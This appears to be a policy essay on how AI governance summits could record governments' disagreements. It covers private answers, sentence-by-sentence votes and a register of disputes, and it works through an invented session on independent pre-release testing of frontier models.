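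| Anonymity | Names beside every answer | Private answers before and after the discussion | Deliberative Polls; Delphi surveys | Partly. Colleagues in a small network can guess who said what, and delegates may repeat the official line |
| Publicity | A verbatim record of specialists' debates | A prompt account of the arguments without names, and governments' own reasons with names | The Federal Reserve; the UN's 2025 internet negotiations | Well to officials who speak as specialists. Ministers may exaggerate their differences in public |
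| Decision rule | Consensus that counts silence as agreement | An explicit answer from every participant | Experiments on unanimity; Cancún; votes in the UN's disarmament committee | Fairly well, since governments already vote on single paragraphs |
| Control of the draft | A finished text from the host | Several options side by side, which participants can add to | Experiments on leaders; the Policy Delphi; the four models of 2005 | Well, though the United States stayed out in 2005 |
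| Outcome document | A single negotiated text | An agreed text with a list of open disputes | The AI summits; NETmundial; the institutes' lists from San Diego | Directly, but neither list gave names and reasons |
| Work between meetings | Allies who settle a common line in private | Written positions and joint tests | The Federal Reserve; the institutes' joint tests | Well for disputes of fact. Joint tests can't settle disputes of value |

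The most rigorous evidence is on composition, speaking order and anonymity, but it comes mostly from experiments with students and ordinary citizens, who are unlike delegates. The evidence on outcome documents comes from real governments, though nobody has run the same meeting in two formats to compare the results.

### Publicity, unanimity and anonymity

Organisers should publish governments' objections but close the sessions in which specialists argue, because publicity seems to discourage disagreement when speakers risk their own reputations. It made Federal Reserve governors less willing to disagree, though members of the rate-setting committee prepared better. Governments still objected to specific paragraphs in a public session of the UN General Assembly, where the delegates' own reputations were not at risk.

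Specialists would prepare somewhat less well if those sessions were closed. To partly offset this, organisers could publish each specialist's evidence beforehand, under the specialist's name, and keep only the discussion private. Specialists would still have a reputation to protect when writing, but they could admit in the room that someone else's evidence was better.

The experiments on unanimity measured different things. Requiring it helped lone women to be heard in one experiment and led to worse decisions in another. When a group needs everyone's agreement, its members have a reason to ask a quiet member what she thinks and, if she disagrees, to press her to give in.

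An organiser could still ask each government for its position while removing most of the pressure to agree. Each government would answer yes or no to every sentence of the draft text, and any sentence that failed would go into a separate list of disagreements instead of being dropped. The other governments would lose less if one held out, so they would have less reason to pressure it.

This would also make it easier to hold out, and the agreed text would shrink. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. With 24 governments, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. With 89, the number of endorsers on the official New Delhi list, it is 1%. Allies tend to object together, so the real chances are higher. But the calculation helps explain why a text for 89 endorsers has to be so vague, and why explicit answers to each sentence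 suit a smaller group.

Anonymity doesn't remove the wish to agree, as the Delphi experiment with false feedback showed. It can also hide who knows what, and groups in the hidden-profile experiments did better when members had that information. Positions should therefore be anonymous at first, but evidence should carry its contributors' names from the start. Organisers can add names to positions at the end if the people who hold them consent.

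Delegates under instructions may give only the official line, even when they answer anonymously. Organisers could ask each official what their government's position is and what they would advise it to do. Only the second answer needs to be anonymous. Some officials will leave it blank, and the organisers should report how many did.

### A two-day session on independent testing

At the UN Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres stressed the importance of common baselines for frontier systems (the most capable AI models) and common methods to verify them, according to a speaker in a United Nations transcript. That leaves open who should do the verifying and when. Suppose a summit host holds a two-day session on whether governments should require independent testing before a company releases a frontier model. The numbers in this example are invented.

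Forty-eight people take part. There are 24 officials, each from a different government, and eight people each from AI companies, from testing institutes and universities, and from civil society.

1. Three weeks before the session, participants privately rate the requirement from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They give their main reason and send one finding that they think others may not have seen. Officials give both their government's position and their own advice. Going by participants' own views, 19 favour the requirement (7 to 10), 12 are in the middle and 17 oppose it (0 to 3). For five officials, the government's position and their own advice fall into different groups.
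2. On the first morning, participants discuss evidence only. They have sent in 31 different findings, 12 of which came from a single person. The chair starts with those 12, because a group is least likely to bring them up unprompted. At noon the organisers show how many people gave each rating, without names. They leave out the average, because people tend to drift towards a single figure.
3. In the afternoon, participants split into eight groups of six, each with three officials, one company employee, one tester and one person from civil society. The organisers use the private ratings to put at least two supporters and two opponents in every group. Each group has a moderator and three hours, under the Chatham House Rule. It doesn't look for a common position. Its members write down what divides them, in words that both sides accept as fair. The groups produce 21 questions, which the organisers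 merge overnight into seven: three about facts, two about values and two about interests.
4. On the second morning, participants answer again in private. Two groups have suggested a narrower rule. Testers would check only whether a model helps people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the company could release it after 30 days if they had found nothing. The organisers add this option to the form and ask anyone who has changed position to say why.
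5. In the afternoon, the organisers put six draft sentences to the 24 governments, which answer yes or no to each in writing, without seeing one another's answers. Three officials need ten days to consult their capitals. Four sentences get 24 yeses and become the agreed text. The other two, a duty to test and the 30-day limit, get 15 and 17. They go into a register of disagreements.

| Private view | First answers | Second answers |
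|---|---|---|
| Favour the requirement | 19 | 22 |
| In the middle | 12 | 13 |
| Oppose it | 17 | 13 |
| Accept the narrower rule | not on the form | 33 |

Seven people changed groups. Five named a fact or argument that had persuaded them. The other two gave no reason, so they may have followed the others. The discussion's main result was the narrower rule, which was not on the first form and which 33 of the 48 accept. Those 33 gave their own views, so the organisers must not present them as 33 votes from governments.

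The agreed text fits on one page. The governments promise to warn one another when testers find a serious danger, and to ask developers to describe publicly how they test models before release. They also ask the institute network to run a trial of outside testing, and agree to return to the question in a year.

In the register, each disputed question has an entry with both sides' reasons, the names of those on each side who agree to be named, and the evidence that would change their minds. Each side writes its own part, and nobody else has to approve it. Three of the seven entries are below. They give the number of named governments, where a real register would list the names. The remaining participants said they couldn't judge.

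| Question | One side | The other side | What would change minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: would outside testers find serious dangers that developers miss? | Often. Outsiders bring other methods and have no launch date to meet. (25 participants, 11 governments named) | Rarely. Developers know their models best. (15 participants, 6 governments named) | A trial on six models, with each side's prediction written down first |
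| Value: is a month's delay acceptable if the model could also speed up medical research? | Yes. The harm from a dangerous release may be irreversible. (27 participants, 12 governments named) | No. Patients pay for the delay. (14 participants, 5 governments named) | No test would. Four opponents would accept a delay if hospitals had early access |
| Interest: whose testers should check a model made abroad? | An international team's. Countries without an institute shouldn't depend on a rival's. (20 participants, 9 governments named) | The developer's own government's. Foreign testers could learn trade secrets. (16 participants, 4 governments named) | Better terms. Six opponents would accept foreign testers who worked on the developer's premises |

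A minister who reads this learns that evidence could help with one dispute, but that the other two need a compromise. The declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi don't include this kind of information.

### A trial between meetings

The institute network could try to answer the question about outside testers before the next summit. Suppose those who favour outside testing expect that, in four models out of ten, testers will find a serious danger the developer missed, while opponents expect this in one out of ten. Developers volunteer six unreleased models and hand over their own test results in a sealed file. Two institutes, one from a government on each side of the dispute, then test all six.

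If testers have a chance *r* of finding a missed danger in any one model, their chance of finding one in at least two of the six is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁶ − 6*r*(1 − *r*)⁵. That is 77% if the supporters are right and 11% if the opponents are. An official who starts out thinking the two estimates equally likely should become 87% confident in the supporters' estimate if testers find missed dangers in two or more models, and only 21% confident in it if they find them in one or none.

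Both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious danger, because human judges in the network's third exercise often disagreed about what was harmful. If the two institutes got different results, they could compare code and logs, as in the 2024 pilot. The institutes should then publish the predictions beside the results.

Supporters of outside testing would point out weaknesses in the trial. Developers who know outsiders are about to check their work will test more carefully than usual, and the companies with the most to hide won't volunteer. China has no institute in the network, so unless a Chinese laboratory is invited, Beijing could easily dismiss the result.

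The other two entries need different formats. Citizens in several countries could use a Deliberative Poll to discuss how much delay is acceptable, and negotiators could bargain over who may test a foreign model.

### Proposals for New York and Geneva

Most of the advice to organisers is about attendance, continuity and follow-up. Velasco and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the summits have two tracks. One would cover the governance of advanced AI and might have 16 members, including the United States, China, India and the EU, with the leading companies perhaps as observers. The other would admit many more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest. A small permanent staff would work for successive hosts. The past, current and next hosts would plan together, and ministers and technical experts would meet between summits.

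In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues renewed the case for the two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. They argue that the series still relies on informal arrangements and each host's preferred agenda.

None of these four measures deals with how a summit should record disagreement. The 2025 memo warns that universal participation risks "watered-down outcomes", but gives this as a reason for a smaller group. The measures would still help, because a permanent staff could keep a register going when the host changes, and the technical meetings could take up its factual questions. A group of 16 could also respond explicitly to each sentence of a text.

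However, with one track on risks and another on opportunities, participants would not have to settle the disagreement over priorities that appeared at the UN Dialogue. The hosts would need at least one session where members of both tracks argue about priorities.

The memo also shows how hard it is to record disagreement in a joint document. Its 30 contributors include people from Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment. A note near the front states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation, so readers can't tell who disagreed with what. The UN's scientific panel used much the same disclaimer.

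The advice that deals most directly with dissent was written before the first UN Dialogue. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) advised organisers to use the fact that "nothing is being negotiated" to make candour acceptable. They proposed building each session around a few questions, with short contributions and a moderator who would identify where participants agreed and disagreed.

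But Camelli and de Mooij also wanted the process to end in a negotiated roadmap with six annexes within about two years. Delegates who expect their remarks to shape a negotiating text have less reason to be candid, even in a session without negotiation. The second Dialogue will face this problem in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, need the "common understandings" for a review that September of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

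The first co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Readers therefore know the subjects of the disagreement but not each government's position. The new co-chairs could ask every government for half a page on each of the three subjects and publish the answers, which wouldn't need to be negotiated, beside the common understandings.

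Civil society groups want more chances to reply to governments. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complained that opportunities for direct engagement had been limited. They asked the new co-chairs to attend the IGF in December and to explain the role of session chairs more clearly. They also wanted at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. These changes would improve the debate, but the coalitions did not ask for a record of who disagreed with whom.

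People consulted about the Geneva summit disagreed about how it should handle dissent. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a round table of 42 people and 52 substantive written submissions. Some respondents wanted decision simulations and "sessions designed for structured disagreement" instead of panels. Several others thought the Swiss should start with outcomes that have broad support and leave divisive issues for later.

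The respondents who wanted structured disagreement also wanted participants to "reach a position together" at the end. That brings back the pressure to agree, so it would be better to end by collecting participants' answers privately after the discussion. Starting with the easy subjects is sensible if the hard ones have a date. The move from the Paris summit to the New Delhi summit suggests that hosts will keep putting the hard subjects off without one.

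The Swiss organisers did ask contributors to think about likely opponents. Respondents named large American technology companies, the rivalry between the United States and China, and people who want either minimal or heavy-handed regulation. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace list these as "friction points" but don't give the opponents' reasons. The organisers could invite those opponents to a preparatory event and ask them why they object.

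In a May 2026 workshop with Swiss officials, more than 65 participants discussed how to follow up on summit promises. According to the Global Network Initiative, they wanted a public register of commitments in which each promise has a named owner, a timeline and a review between summits. They also discussed the traffic-light system that observers use to track the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records. The register could also list disagreements, with a colour showing whether each question is open, being tested or settled.

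The New York meeting comes seven weeks before Geneva. Seven weeks is too short for a trial, but governments could submit positions in New York that the Swiss then use to choose their sessions. The preparatory events on the "Road to Geneva" could collect the private answers.

### The case for consensus texts and other objections

Supporters of agreed texts can point out that even weak ones may lead to binding rules. Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits. On this view, a list of disagreements gives up a useful appearance of agreement, because governments sometimes come to hold positions they first accepted out of politeness.

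The invented session keeps an agreed text for this reason. The text is short, but 24 governments agreed to every sentence, so it should be a firmer basis for later rules than a longer text that some of them only tolerated. The EU code was also probably based on the companies' promises in Seoul, which were much more specific than the governments' declarations.

Publishing an objection may harden a government's position and have legal effects. Customary international law forms from what states do and accept as law, and a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming may not be bound by it. Organisers could let objections lapse after a year unless the government renews them, but anyone could still find the lapsed ones.

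Opponents of regulation could also cite a register to argue that experts disagree and nobody should act yet. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms under discussion. They want the Dialogue to separate these documented harms from issues that need more deliberation, and to use the documented harms to set obligations for companies and governments.

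The register should record that distinction by giving each entry a type, so that a government that objects because its companies would lose money can't present its objection as scientific doubt. Each entry should also have a date by which the institutes expect an answer. Governments can act while a dispute is open. In the invented session, the 17 governments that accept a 30-day limit could adopt it among themselves. This reply is inadequate when people disagree about which harms are settled. A determined government can also raise a new factual question each time the institutes answer an old one, and no format can prevent that.

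Delegates can take part in the discussion without departing from their instructions. They need permission only to explain their government's reasons and to say what might change its position. Organisers can request this in the invitation, months ahead, when officials at home are still writing the instructions. A government may refuse because the answer would reveal its bargaining position. Organisers should then print "no answer" in the register so that readers can see who refused. The governments whose reasons matter most, those of the United States and China, may be among the most likely to refuse.

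Civil society groups have good reason to worry about closed rooms. Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, said after the July meetings in Geneva that even "a genuinely inclusive forum" had left industry and citizens outside the room (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2026). Participants in the Swiss round table warned against a "closed club". But a session can exclude cameras and still include activists, and civil society has eight of the 48 seats in the example. Participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop said that help with travel and visas would have to come first, because the groups with the most relevant experience often can't afford to attend.

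Someone still has to choose those eight people, and everyone else has to trust the published account. Organisers could draw the names by lot from the groups that apply, and let anyone else submit a written entry to the register. Aneja and Gupta warn that bringing officials, executives and activists into the same room doesn't remove the hierarchies between them. A small group with a moderator should help a little, but an activist will still have less influence than the company whose model the group is discussing.

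Finally, governments could use the register for show, by writing entries for their voters or setting conditions that nobody could meet. An organiser can make this harder by accepting only conditions that name an observable result and a date, and by publishing predictions that will later prove right or wrong. Governments should also be free to submit a short entry or none.

These rules work only while few people care about the register. Once newspapers start quoting it, foreign ministries will clear every word, and allies will submit identical entries. The register would then be little more than a set of national statements. The private answers would still be useful, because they would show how far the published entries differed from what participants thought.

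### How to tell whether a format worked

Organisers usually count participants and signatures, which don't measure candour. The length of a register doesn't either, since a host could fill one with trivial disputes. The measures in this table would be more informative. The results are again from the invented session.

| Measure | How to collect it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who privately doubt a sentence their government accepted | Anonymous form a week after the session | 3 of 24 |
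| Findings known to one person at the start that others later gave as a reason | Compare the evidence sent in with the second answers | 7 of 12 |
| Participants who can state the other side's main reason to that side's satisfaction | Everyone writes it down before and after, and two opponents judge it | 14 of 48 before, 35 after |
| People who changed position and could say why | Second private answers | 5 of 7 |
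| Factual questions that a trial settled or narrowed by the next meeting | The register, a year later | 1 of 3 |

The ability to state the other side's reason is probably the best of these measures for a summit, because delegates under instructions can learn why others disagree without changing their own position. It is also hard to fake when opponents judge it. The number of people who changed their minds is a poor measure for ministers, and even among specialists it can reflect conformity.

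With only one session, organizers would have nothing to compare these figures to. At a summit with 16 working sessions, they could pick eight by lot for the new format, run the others as ordinary panels, and give everyone the same forms. With so few sessions, only a large difference would show up, but the results would still be better evidence than anyone has now about how governments behave in different formats.

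The host should also write down in advance what would count as failure. For instance, it might decide to abandon the register if, after two summits, a quarter of officials still privately doubted sentences that their governments had accepted, or if no government had revised an entry after a trial. It could keep the private questions in any case, since asking them takes almost no effort.
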